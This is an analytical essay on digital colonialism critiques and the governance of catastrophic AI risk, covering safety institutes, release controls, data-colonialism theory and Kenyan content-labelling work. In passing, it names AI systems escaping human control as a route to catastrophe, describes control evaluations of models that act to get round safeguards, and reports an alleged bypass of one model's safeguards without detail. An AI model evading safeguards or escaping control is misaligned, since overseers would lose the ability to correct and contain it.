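# Digital colonialism critiques and the governance of catastrophic AI risk

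## What is being criticised, and what do the critics claim?

Critics of digital colonialism claim that foreign control of digital infrastructure, data and rules reproduces colonial relations of extraction and dependence. They usually direct this criticism at the technology industry as a whole. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have set up a few institutions specifically to prevent the most capable AI models from causing a catastrophe. How far the criticism applies to these institutions is a separate question.

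Some related terms have narrower meanings. Data colonialism is Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's theory that appropriating human life as data continues colonialism's seizure of resources. Coloniality means the patterns of power and knowledge that colonial rule created and that outlast it. Decolonial AI is scholarship that uses the idea of coloniality to criticise and redesign AI research, products and governance.

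Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest models in OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude series. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that a frontier model may have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Catastrophic risk is the risk of sudden harm on the scale of mass death or very large economic loss, with exact thresholds that differ between laws and companies. An engineered epidemic or an attack that shuts down a power grid would count, but a slow fall in wages would not, however many people it hurt, because it isn't sudden. Most deployment harm, which arises from how people use a system in a particular place, would not count either. For example, a welfare office's software might wrongly remove families from its rolls, which can happen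 even with a primitive model.

Ireri and colleagues repeat a common classification of routes to catastrophe: malicious use, competitive races that push developers to cut corners, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and systems that escape human control. Developers test for a shorter list of risks, and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research appear most often in their policies.

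### Five kinds of institution

In a company safety framework, a developer states which capabilities it regards as dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, developers promised to publish such frameworks. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, which tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each company largely assesses itself. Some outside checking may follow in the United States, where six companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

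AI safety or security institutes test models for governments. Britain set up its institute in November 2023. The American one dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (MeriTalk, *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, 2026). It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes its focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute. Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the issue had gained attention there during a debate over whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to attack the country's financial system. These institutes have limited power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach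 Needs a Second Act* that the British institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

The institutes have an international network, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members in mid-2026 as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network does not license or ban anything. Its main product so far is a guide for outside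 evaluators, with advice on choosing test objectives, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability.

Frontier AI laws require parts of this practice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires developers to publish a framework for setting thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and assessing models against them. New York's RAISE Act, in the version that Ireri and colleagues describe, requires developers to have a written testing protocol before they deploy a model. Ireri and colleagues also cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires risk management throughout the life of any system it classes as "high-risk", a category that covers much more than catastrophic risk.

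Scientific assessments provide a shared account of the danger. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, whose first author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its 2025 edition divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are the broader effects of AI on society. The report is not binding, but other researchers use its categories. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) criticises the safety debate for leaving out African perspectives, but still organises its own survey of African risks under the report's three headings.

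Government control of access is the newest of the five. An American executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. All of this is formally voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but it may not be voluntary in practice. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models, though that account rests on unnamed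 sources. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

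### From threshold to release

The five form a sequence. A company, legislature or agency sets a threshold, which is a level of capability, such as skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, above which a model needs special handling. Scientific assessments help determine which capabilities need a threshold. Testers from the company, a state institute or a private firm then run safety evaluations, whose results inform the decision on release. A capability evaluation measures whether the model can perform a dangerous task, a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do when it has a choice, and a control evaluation checks whether safeguards hold when the model acts to get round them. The developer then releases the model, delays it, or opts for restricted release, which gives only approved users access to the model or its most dangerous functions. A government may overrule that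 decision.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 went through most of these steps. According to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic limited it to selected organisations, about 200 of them by June. In June the company launched one underlying model as both Fable 5, for the public, with safeguards against cyber misuse, and Mythos 5, for approved partners, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that in the weeks before the launch, the company, the American government, the British institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

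On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way round the safeguards, and it objected that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that could also be found with other public models. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government lifted the controls about three weeks later and also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Even close allies have faced such controls. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access was restored after 17 days.

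### The four claims

Critics who speak of colonialism in AI are making four claims, which often arrive in the same paragraph but rest on different evidence.

One criticism is that companies elsewhere profit from data that poorer countries supply. Segun and colleagues count "data-colonial dependency" among Africa's AI risks and describe the strategies of American and Chinese actors on the continent as "something of a digital land grab". This claim is in slight tension with another complaint in the same literature. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, object that the data behind the leading models often underrepresents people outside the West, and report that only 37% of Africans use the internet, against 67% of people worldwide. Both complaints can be true, since a company can take people's data without fair return and still take too little of it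 to serve them. But the second makes it less likely that the poorest countries supply much of the data that frontier models learn from.

Critics also claim that poorer countries supply cheap data work, in which people are paid to label, rate, filter or write material for AI systems. This claim is about the extraction of labour, so the relevant evidence concerns wages, contracts and working conditions. Some data work also goes into safety measures, so the claim bears more directly on catastrophic-risk institutions than a general complaint about the industry would.

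Critics also claim that poorer countries bear the harms. Segun and colleagues cite AI-altered audio in Kenya's 2022 election, deepfakes and machine-written hate speech during the Tigray War in Ethiopia, and activists in Zimbabwe who fear that facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo will be used for surveillance. Okolo and Raji add that systems built around Western data often fail under other conditions. Nearly all of these harms come from deployment. Ireri and colleagues instead argue that a frontier model that becomes part of fragile, interdependent infrastructure could set off a disaster that no test designed elsewhere would have covered. They present this possibility as a reason to investigate, and it is much less established than the incidents described in the other two works.

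Finally, the critics claim that others write the rules. Okolo and Raji argue that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set standards in practice, while the United States and the European Union lead on regulation. EU standards also tend to become the norm in countries that did not help draft them, a tendency known as the "Brussels Effect". Most of Okolo and Raji's examples, such as the AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, concern AI in general. The June directive is a more relevant example for the institutions at issue here, because a single government, acting on an undisclosed concern, cut off a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

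These criticisms are not objections to preventing catastrophe. Segun and colleagues accept that frontier models pose risks to everyone, though not equally, and they want an African AI Safety Institute.

### "Global South" and "Global Majority"

Much of the literature uses "Global South" for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, most of them former colonies, and "North" for rich countries, including Australia. Okolo and Raji prefer the newer term "Global Majority", which refers to these countries' share of the world's population instead of a compass direction. They apply it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and where communities "have been racialized into ethnic minority groupings".

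Either label puts India and Malawi in one group. Okolo and Raji write that India is building significant AI capabilities of its own and that Bangalore is an emerging centre of the industry. Malawi is a low-income country, and only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access. It is not among the 13 African states that Okolo and Raji found to have an AI strategy or draft policy in July 2025. China fits even less well. It holds 69.7% of AI patents by Okolo and Raji's figures, against 14.2% for the United States, and it is one of the countries accused in the complaint about a land grab. Singapore and South Korea were colonies within living memory and now have seats in the network of institutes. "Poorer countries", meaning low- and middle-income ones, is a plainer term that implies nothing about history, although it too covers both India and Malawi.

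### How a claim reaches an institution

Suppose that one of the four claims is true. It can count against a catastrophic-risk institution in three ways.

A digital colonialism critique may show that the institution it criticises will be worse at preventing catastrophe. Even an official who cared only about preventing catastrophe would have reason to consider such a critique. Ireri and colleagues, for example, argue that if test designers assume reliable power and well-staffed hospitals, a model can pass their tests and still contribute to mass death in a place that has neither.

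A criticism may show that an institution lacks the right to decide for the people it affects, even if it does its job perfectly. Most of the people outside the United States whom the June directive cut off had no vote for the government that issued it. Whether that gives them a grievance depends on when people affected by a decision are owed a say in it, which is contested.

A critique may also show that an institution's measures distribute burdens and protection unfairly. Restricted release could let banks in one country fix a software flaw months before banks in another learn of it. Critics can judge such measures by a standard the network's founders set. In their mission statement, which the Canadian ministry ISED published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they hope for AI's benefits to be shared "amongst countries at all stages of development".

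Showing that the AI industry is unjust does not by itself show that its safeguards against catastrophic risk are ineffective, unfair or illegitimate. Each of those conclusions needs a further premise. Suppose a developer pays a firm in a poorer country to label chatbot answers, and the workers earn too little to live on. Even if the pay is unjust, it doesn't follow that the developer's safety framework will fail to catch a model that can help someone make a pathogen. But if the labels train the filter that blocks requests for weapons advice, and exhausted people label badly, then low pay weakens a safeguard. If the filter works well, but workers had to read about torture and abuse for months to build it, then they have borne a burden for protection that mostly goes to others. And if the framework determines what they must read, with no way for them to contest it, they may have a complaint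 about its authority. None of these premises would hold if the same workers were labelling photographs of shoes for a shopping assistant, though their pay would be just as unjust. Each premise therefore needs evidence about the particular contract.

A critic could reply that an institution which clears a model for release shares the blame for how the company made it. That is also a further premise, and it is disputable, since a bridge inspector is not usually held responsible for the builders' wages. The public might hold the inspector responsible if the certificate led people to believe that the whole project was decent, so whether an institution shares the blame depends largely on what it promises when it calls a model safe. Segun and colleagues take "AI safety" to cover significant threats to humanity and the environment, including labour disruption, which is much more than an institution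 promises if it tests only for cyberattacks and weapons.

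## What does the theory of data colonialism claim, and is the comparison sound?

A critic could make all four claims without mentioning colonialism. Critics who do mention it think today's technology industry shares something important with colonial rule, but they disagree about what that is. Several historians and social scientists doubt that the comparison explains much.

### Data as a new land grab

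The best-known version of the digital colonialism critique is the theory of data colonialism, which the communication scholars Couldry and Mejias (2018) set out in the article *Data colonialism* and developed in two books, *The Costs of Connection* (2019) and *Data Grab* (2024). Their argument starts from economic history. From about 1500, European powers seized land, raw materials and labour around the world, and this wealth later fed industrial capitalism. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, follow Sven Beckert, a historian of the cotton trade, in putting slavery and forced labour at the core of capitalism's history, whereas traditional Marxists treated slavery and the plantation as an early phase that capitalism left behind. They reason that if colonial seizure made industrial capitalism possible, another seizure could be laying the foundations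 of whatever comes next.

According to this theory, companies now seize daily life. A phone records where its owner walks, how long she sleeps and whom she writes to, and a company turns the record into something it can sell or use to train a model. Couldry and Mejias reserve the term "data colonialism" for this conversion of people's lives into data for profit, so a library that scans its catalogue doesn't count. They regard the conversion as a new kind of resource extraction, on a par with the land grab that began historical colonialism.

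Colonisers also needed a justification. *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (Couldry and Mejias, 2026) reduces colonialism to two principles: a drive to seize vast assets across the world for the benefit of an elite, and a mindset that justifies the seizure. In two of their books, Couldry and Mejias illustrate the mindset with the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read out to indigenous Americans in a language they did not understand. It told them to accept Spanish rule and the superiority of the Catholic Church or face dispossession and enslavement. Couldry and Mejias compare it with the terms and conditions that people accept with one click. They see a modern justification in the promise that companies could understand, develop and even save the world if they collected enough data about it.

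The theory is older than ChatGPT, but it extends easily to language models. Couldry's *AI as knowledge capture and colonial landgrab* (2023) describes everything people communicate as "data territory" for AI. In their 2026 essay, Couldry and Mejias add that developers treat almost everything artists, musicians and writers have made as fair game for training. They also apply the theory to the land and natural resources that AI infrastructure uses up.

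Thatcher and colleagues (2016) offered "data colonialism" as a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias mean more than that, but according to Arun (2025), in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, they disclaim a literal comparison in *Data Grab* and describe a "new colonialism" that runs parallel to the old one and is linked to it. They divide both into four stages: exploration, exploitation, expansion and extermination. Extermination is hard to match literally with what a data company does. Couldry and Mejias also list differences from historical colonialism. The new kind involves less physical violence, has two centres, China and the West, and may disrupt people's ways of life less visibly.

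Perfil's *Colonialismo de datos*, a Spanish-language statement of the theory, names two features that distinguish colonialism from other seizures of property. The first is its worldwide scale, with European colonisers acquiring some 620,000 square kilometres a year between 1875 and 1914. The second is how long its effects last, as a comparison of England with Zimbabwe still shows. The data economy is also worldwide in scale, but companies have collected personal data on this scale for only about 25 years. Nobody can know yet whether the effects will last for centuries, so on this point the theory is a forecast.

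The comparison with land also has a weak point. A farmer who loses her field can no longer plant it, whereas a novelist whose book a company copies still has the book. The novelist may have lost income, control or bargaining power, which are real losses but differ from dispossession. Arun, who is sympathetic to the theory, also objects to the image of extraction, because data has no raw form. Someone first decides what to record and how to categorize people. She thinks the harm in this is often more like rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers than stealing the community's oil.

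### Infrastructure, algorithms and empires

Michael Kwet, who writes about "digital colonialism", is more interested in who owns the infrastructure. His 2019 article on South Africa, whose abstract Statewatch published, argues that American multinationals exercise "imperial control" through software, hardware and network connectivity, and that this leads to other kinds of domination. His essay *Digital colonialism*, published by the Transnational Institute, gives the historical precedent that colonial powers depended on owning territory and infrastructure. By the late nineteenth century, for example, the British Empire relied on undersea telegraph cables. A commentary in the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, compares the technology companies with colonial railways. Local people could ride these railways, but the owners chose the routes, which typically ran from mines and plantations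 to ports.

States matter more in Kwet's version. He argues that intelligence agencies in rich countries work with domestic companies to spy on people in poorer countries. Someone who agreed with him would worry more about whether Kenya could keep its hospitals and ministries running if a foreign supplier withdrew than about how much data a Kenyan user gives away.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, apply the concept of coloniality to algorithms. Two of the three worked at DeepMind when they wrote the paper, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They distinguish three ways in which AI can continue colonial patterns of power:

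- Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated decisions extend the subordination of one social group to another. They cite predictive policing in New Delhi and software in the American courts that relies on records of discriminatory policing.
- Algorithmic exploitation occurs when the industry takes unfair advantage of people who are often already marginalised. It covers badly paid data work and also the testing of unfinished systems where the law is weak. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica, for example, tried out its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in Britain and the United States.
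- Algorithmic dispossession occurs when regulatory policies concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority.

Mohamed and colleagues discuss AI governance under the heading of dispossession, asking whom the rules protect and who can impose them on others. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines that found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia under-represented in the debate. They also note that India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit because they did not see their interests reflected in it. Both examples concern general rules about data and ethics, since there were no company safety frameworks or state testing institutes in 2020.

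But Mohamed and colleagues do comment on the ideas from which those institutions grew. They criticise the Asilomar principles, a list that AI researchers drew up in 2017, for concentrating on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence. They call both issues critical, but object that the list overlooks people in conflict zones in developing countries, who are the first to feel risks to peace and security. This is slightly unfair, because the list includes principles on shared benefit and shared prosperity, though it provides no means of achieving either. Technical safety research tries to make AI systems act on human values, and Mohamed and colleagues ask whose values those are and who gets to specify them. They want researchers to discuss "social safety" as well, and do not suggest abandoning technical safety.

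In MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), the journalist Karen Hao reported that a growing number of scholars saw AI as repeating the patterns of colonial history. She added that saying the industry repeats colonial violence would diminish past traumas. Two books from 2025 use the word "empire" instead. Hao's *Empire of AI* is about OpenAI, while Rachel Adams's *The New Empire of AI: The Future of Global Inequality* is more concerned with the gap between countries. In an interview with the podcast Speaking Out of Place, Hao argues that OpenAI's mission helps it gather talent and capital and sweep away regulation and dissent, and that the mission is vague enough for the company's leaders to reinterpret as they need. This is relevant to catastrophic risk because a company can also cite the danger of AI as a reason it should be the one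 to build it.

### Where the versions disagree

| | Who colonises | Who is colonised | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couldry and Mejias | Mostly companies, in China and the West | Potentially everyone | Control of their lives, which companies convert into data |
| Kwet | American companies, with states as partners | Poorer countries | Control of software, hardware and networks |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Governments and companies at the centres of power | Poorer countries, and marginalised groups anywhere | Fair treatment, fair pay and a say in the rules |

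The biggest disagreement is over who is colonised. Theorists of data colonialism treat social life in general as the colonised territory, whereas theorists of digital colonialism still see colonialism as a relation between rich and poor countries, a distinction *Theorising Digital Dispossession* also draws. The first position oddly implies that a student in Boston who is online all day is more colonised than a farmer in Malawi who has never used the internet, because the student yields far more data. Couldry and Mejias reply that the effects are worst where data extraction meets the legacy of historical colonialism. That is plausible, but then the legacy, not the data, explains why the farmer is worse off.

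Kwet's position avoids this problem, but Couldry and Mejias object that he says little about Chinese companies in Africa. They also suspect that what he describes could be called ordinary surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour, that happens to take place in former colonies. They have a similar worry about "technocolonialism", the scholar Mirca Madianou's term for how aid agencies and their technology partners use refugees' data. They find it unclear whether the term also covers poor people in rich countries whose data is extracted in much the same way.

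The choice of version matters a good deal for catastrophic-risk institutions. If every user is colonised, an American and a Kenyan have much the same complaint against OpenAI, and it has little to do with how OpenAI tests for biological weapons. Kwet's version is more relevant, because in a restricted release the owner of the infrastructure, or the owner's government, decides who may use it. The June directive against Anthropic's models was the kind of control Kwet describes, although officials justified it on security grounds. Mohamed and colleagues criticise the institutions most directly, by asking who writes the rules and whose idea of safety the rules contain.

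### Slobodian's objections

In *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter, the Boston University historian Quinn Slobodian doubts that the word "empire" explains anything, though he allows that it can rouse people against real injustices. The title refers to the 1955 conference of newly independent Asian and African states in Bandung, Indonesia. Slobodian also welcomes the attention that critics now pay to power, land and energy.

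Slobodian's historical objection is that empires relied on local middlemen and trade, whereas the critics imagine a central power that takes everything and leaves ruin behind. Empires tried to rule cheaply, so they delegated to local authorities and used a "comprador" class of local middlemen to find the goods they wanted. They also traded, though on unequal terms. Silver from the mine at Potosí, in present-day Bolivia, mattered largely because China wanted it and had little interest in other European goods. Slobodian notes that Couldry and Mejias mention go-betweens only as interpreters at the start of the plunder, although the entire system depended on them.

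This objection corrects the comparison more than it refutes it. A critic who accepted it would look for today's middlemen, such as the local firms that recruit data workers for foreign clients or the ministries that sign contracts for foreign software. Including them would make the comparison more accurate and spread the blame more widely.

Slobodian also argues that users partly benefit from the system. More than half of Americans hold shares in the big technology companies, directly or through pensions and funds, so they profit when those companies harvest their data. They also get pleasure and convenience from the products. He suggests that such users are less like a conquered native population than like "creoles", his word for settlers who mixed with indigenous people and were both exploited and beneficiaries. This is a serious problem for a theory that everyone is colonised, but much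 less of one for Kwet, because, as Slobodian says, it applies to people in rich countries. A taxi driver in Nairobi may enjoy Google Maps, but he probably doesn't have a pension invested in Google.

Another difference is that people under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, while data capture is mostly invisible to the people subject to it, who often need somebody else to point it out. Slobodian writes that to save the analogy, critics would have to appeal to internalised oppression, the contested idea that people absorb their rulers' view of them. A defender could answer that people can be wronged without knowing it, as when a trustee embezzles from a pension fund, but unnoticed theft does not much resemble colonial rule. The objection has little force outside the claim about data, however, because somebody who reads descriptions of violence all day for low pay knows it, as does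 a company that loses access to a model overnight.

Finally, Slobodian thinks that ordinary capitalism may account for the facts. In the 1970s, poorer countries already had to worry that the wrong policy would drive away American companies or provoke a proxy military intervention. If today's technology companies have the same kind of power over governments, "transnational corporate power" describes it well enough, and calling it an empire is harmless but adds little. He would rather borrow from economics. Gig workers who find one another online and engineers who protest against military contracts are behaving like a class, and the tech workers' movement talks about walkouts and strikes rather than serfdom and empire.

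### The reply, and what it costs

Couldry and Mejias replied in December 2026 and conceded a good deal, agreeing that capitalism remains the mode of production that orders the world. They say they are claiming that colonial continuities brought capitalism to its present stage, and they do not regard the present as "a cheap copy of the past". They also insist on distinguishing empire from colonialism. This helps them because much of Slobodian's evidence is about how empires governed, and a definition of colonialism as seizure plus justification does not mention government.

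Couldry and Mejias had used the same definition against an earlier objection. The media scholars Segura and Waisbord argued in 2019 that data practices cannot be colonial because they lack brutal physical violence. Couldry and Mejias replied that colonisers' methods always varied, and that legal and scientific forms of domination replaced some of the physical violence as colonial societies developed. They had already written in *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019) that the modes and intensities of dispossession had changed while the underlying drive remained the same.

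But the definition becomes very thin. E-International Relations' *Between Knowledge and Value* (2023) agrees that today's data practices are a form of colonial violence, but objects that colonialism was never a single process of appropriation that a theorist can separate from its time and place. Rulers also used colonies to test techniques of government and create the conditions for capitalism to expand. Calzati, in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, calls the theory's concept of colonialism "essentialist", citing China in particular. China suffered foreign encroachment in the nineteenth century and is now, for Couldry and Mejias, one of the two centres of data colonialism. This is easy to reconcile with a theory of seizure, but not with a theory in which today's injustices follow the old colonial map. The commentator Orit Halpern accepts that colonial logics still shape data infrastructure,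 but asks scholars to trace them through specific colonies and archives and warns against broad analogies between past empires and present platforms.

One way to decide between Slobodian and his opponents is to ask what colonial history explains that the pursuit of profit does not. Companies send data work to places where wages are low and people read English. Profit explains why they want such workers, but colonial history helps explain where they find them. Many Kenyans and Filipinos read English because Britain and the United States once ruled their countries. Mohamed and colleagues also cite research that ties present economic inequalities, and the enforcement of labour law, to colonial history.

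This supports a modest version of the theory, on which the AI industry profits from inequalities that colonialism left behind. It gives much less support to the ambitious version, on which data extraction is a new phase of colonialism. To defend that version, Couldry and Mejias must show that taking data resembles taking land in the respects that made taking land so terrible. Consent was often fictitious in both cases, and the scale is comparable. But data extraction mostly lacks the violence, permanent loss and foreign rule that came with taking land.

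### Does the frame deny African agency?

Some critics object that talk of colonialism insults the people it is meant to defend. As Couldry and Mejias report, the sociologist Antonio Casilli warned in 2017 of a "neocolonialism pitfall", in which scholars treat every unequal relation between countries as colonial. They then portray formerly colonised countries only as victims of outside powers, unable to change or act for themselves. Casilli still saw a use for decolonial thinking and proposed a more careful version of it for the study of digital labour.

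The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò goes further in *Against Decolonisation: Taking African Agency Seriously* (2022). He accepts decolonisation in the sense of ending foreign rule, but objects to a much broader sense, on which Africans remain colonised as long as they keep ideas, languages or institutions that came with the colonisers. On that view, an African who defends constitutional democracy or writes in English is still under foreign influence, even if she has thought about it and decided that it is right. The view also makes colonialism the centre of African history, and leaves little room for what Africans did before, during and after it. Táíwò writes about African political and intellectual life, not AI, but his argument applies to AI regulation too. If Ghana's parliament copied part of the European Union's AI Act, a critic might call this the Brussels Effect and a sign of coloniality,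 when the members may have read the law and agreed with it.

A defender can reply that people may choose freely among options that others have narrowed unfairly. If a ministry copies European rules because its exporters would otherwise lose the European market, it has acted rationally but had little say. Critics can describe that constraint without denying the ministry's agency, just as they can describe a monopoly without denying that its customers can think. The better decolonial work also fully recognizes agency. Couldry and Mejias credit Madianou with showing how people resist technocolonialism, and they themselves argue that resistance is always local. India, Indonesia and South Africa exercised agency when they refused to sign the G20 declaration. Arun recounts an example from *Data Grab* in which Māori people recorded their own language and knowledge on their own terms, instead of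 leaving companies to do it.

So Táíwò's objection doesn't defeat the critique, but it does mean that critics can't treat the foreign origin of a rule or a safety test as evidence of domination. They have to show what alternatives a country had and what it would have lost by choosing one of them. Africans who want to join the international network of AI safety institutes, as Kenya has done, may be endorsing its purpose and not merely submitting to it.

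### What depends on the word

The word has spread well beyond universities. Couldry and Mejias report that Pope Leo XIV used "colonialism" in a 2026 encyclical to describe the power of the AI industry. In China's state-run Global Times, the director of an institute at Fudan University accuses a few Western countries of "digital colonialism 3.0" and presents China as a supplier of AI for the good of all. A government that makes this charge against a rival has an interest in doing so. That doesn't make the charge false, but it is another reason to ask what the charge means.

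Most of the theory's claims can be made without the comparison to colonialism. One is that employers exploit data workers by taking unfair advantage of people who have few alternatives. If that is true of a labeller in Nairobi, it would be just as true of one in a country that no empire ever ruled. The claim that companies profit from poorer countries' data can also be restated as a claim about unfair exchange, but without the colonial history it no longer implies that a new stage of capitalism is under way.

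The claim about harms requires only that some people bear more than their share of them. History can help explain particular cases. When New Zealand's government first aimed software for predicting child abuse at Māori families, Mohamed and colleagues saw a continuation of older institutional racism, and their complaint is harder to understand without knowing that history. But a flood-warning system that fails because nobody tested it on local rivers is dangerous whatever the country's past.

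The claim that others write the rules still holds as a complaint about dependence or lack of voice, and it may be easier to defend in that form. When the American government cut off foreign nationals in June, it treated Britons and Kenyans alike. Lack of voice covers both cases, but a theory of colonialism would have to explain why Britain, the former coloniser, was treated the same way as its former colony.

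Three further conclusions do need the historical claim. The first is about who owes a remedy. If Kenya is merely dependent, any rich country might be asked to help, but if its dependence results from British rule, Britain has a special duty to repair it. The second is about knowledge. Critics who follow the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who originated the concept of coloniality, argue that colonial rule discredited other people's ways of knowing and made one provincial view pass for universal reason. If they are right, giving poorer countries seats on a scientific panel will not be enough, because the panel's idea of what counts as a risk, or as evidence of one, may already exclude what the new members have to say. The seats would satisfy someone who complains only of a lack of voice.

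Slobodian observes that writers in Quijano's tradition think formal independence did not end colonial hierarchies, and so have little faith in national control of technology as a remedy. If those hierarchies reproduce themselves through whatever institutions come along, a new institution for preventing catastrophe will probably reproduce them too, unless somebody designs it not to. Singapore and South Korea, as former colonies in the network of institutes, count against the strongest form of this prediction. But both are rich, unlike Kenya, so money rather than a colonial past may decide who gets a say.

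## What do poorer countries supply to frontier models, and does safety work depend on it?

Poorer countries supply AI developers with labour and data. The labour is more closely connected to safety, because developers pay people to label harmful text so that software can learn to recognise it. The labour is also better documented, largely because one journalist investigated a small set of contracts in Kenya.

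### How labels become safeguards

To build a filter for harmful content, a developer collects examples, pays people to label them, and trains a model to predict the labels. The model then scores new text, and the developer can block whatever scores too high. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built such a filter for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Harmful text is rare in ordinary use. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so annotators who read prompts at random would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. OpenAI therefore used an earlier version of the filter to pick out prompts that were probably harmful or hard to classify, which turned up as much as 22 times more harmful text than random sampling. This saves money and improves the filter, but it also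 makes harmful material a much larger share of what annotators read.

Developers use human ratings to train the model itself, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into a model that followed instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and OpenAI trained the first to produce answers that the second would rate highly. Raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The trained models also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs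 than GPT-3 when a prompt asked them to be respectful.

Neither technique specifically defends against catastrophe. Markov and colleagues list no category for weapons or cyberattacks, and Ouyang and colleagues told the raters labelling their training data to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. A developer could use the same techniques against requests for weapons advice, but it would need annotators who can recognise dangerous biology. Anthropic has published methods in which a model guided by written principles judges answers or writes the training examples for a content filter. A safeguard against catastrophe may therefore need much less of the kind of labour that OpenAI bought in Kenya.

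### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four anonymous employees. In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company that employs people in Nairobi. About three dozen workers, divided into teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, labelled tens of thousands of passages of text. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI confirmed that the work helped it build a detection tool, which it eventually added to ChatGPT, and remove toxic material from training data.

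OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the workforce, earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. Their basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, then about $170, plus roughly $70 because the material was explicit. The senior staff who checked their labels could earn up to $2 an hour. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

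Sama disputed these figures. It said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid the highest rates. It also said the $12.50 OpenAI paid had to cover infrastructure, benefits and the salaries of team leaders and checkers. Sama's lowest figure is still slightly below the receptionist's minimum, although that minimum is presumably a wage before tax.

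Sama and its workers also disagree about workload and counselling. Three employees said Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them over 1,000 words long, while Sama put the number at 70. All four of Perrigo's interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They said counselling was unhelpful and rare because of pressure to be productive. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It said it had understood that exposure would be limited and that workers could opt out without penalty.

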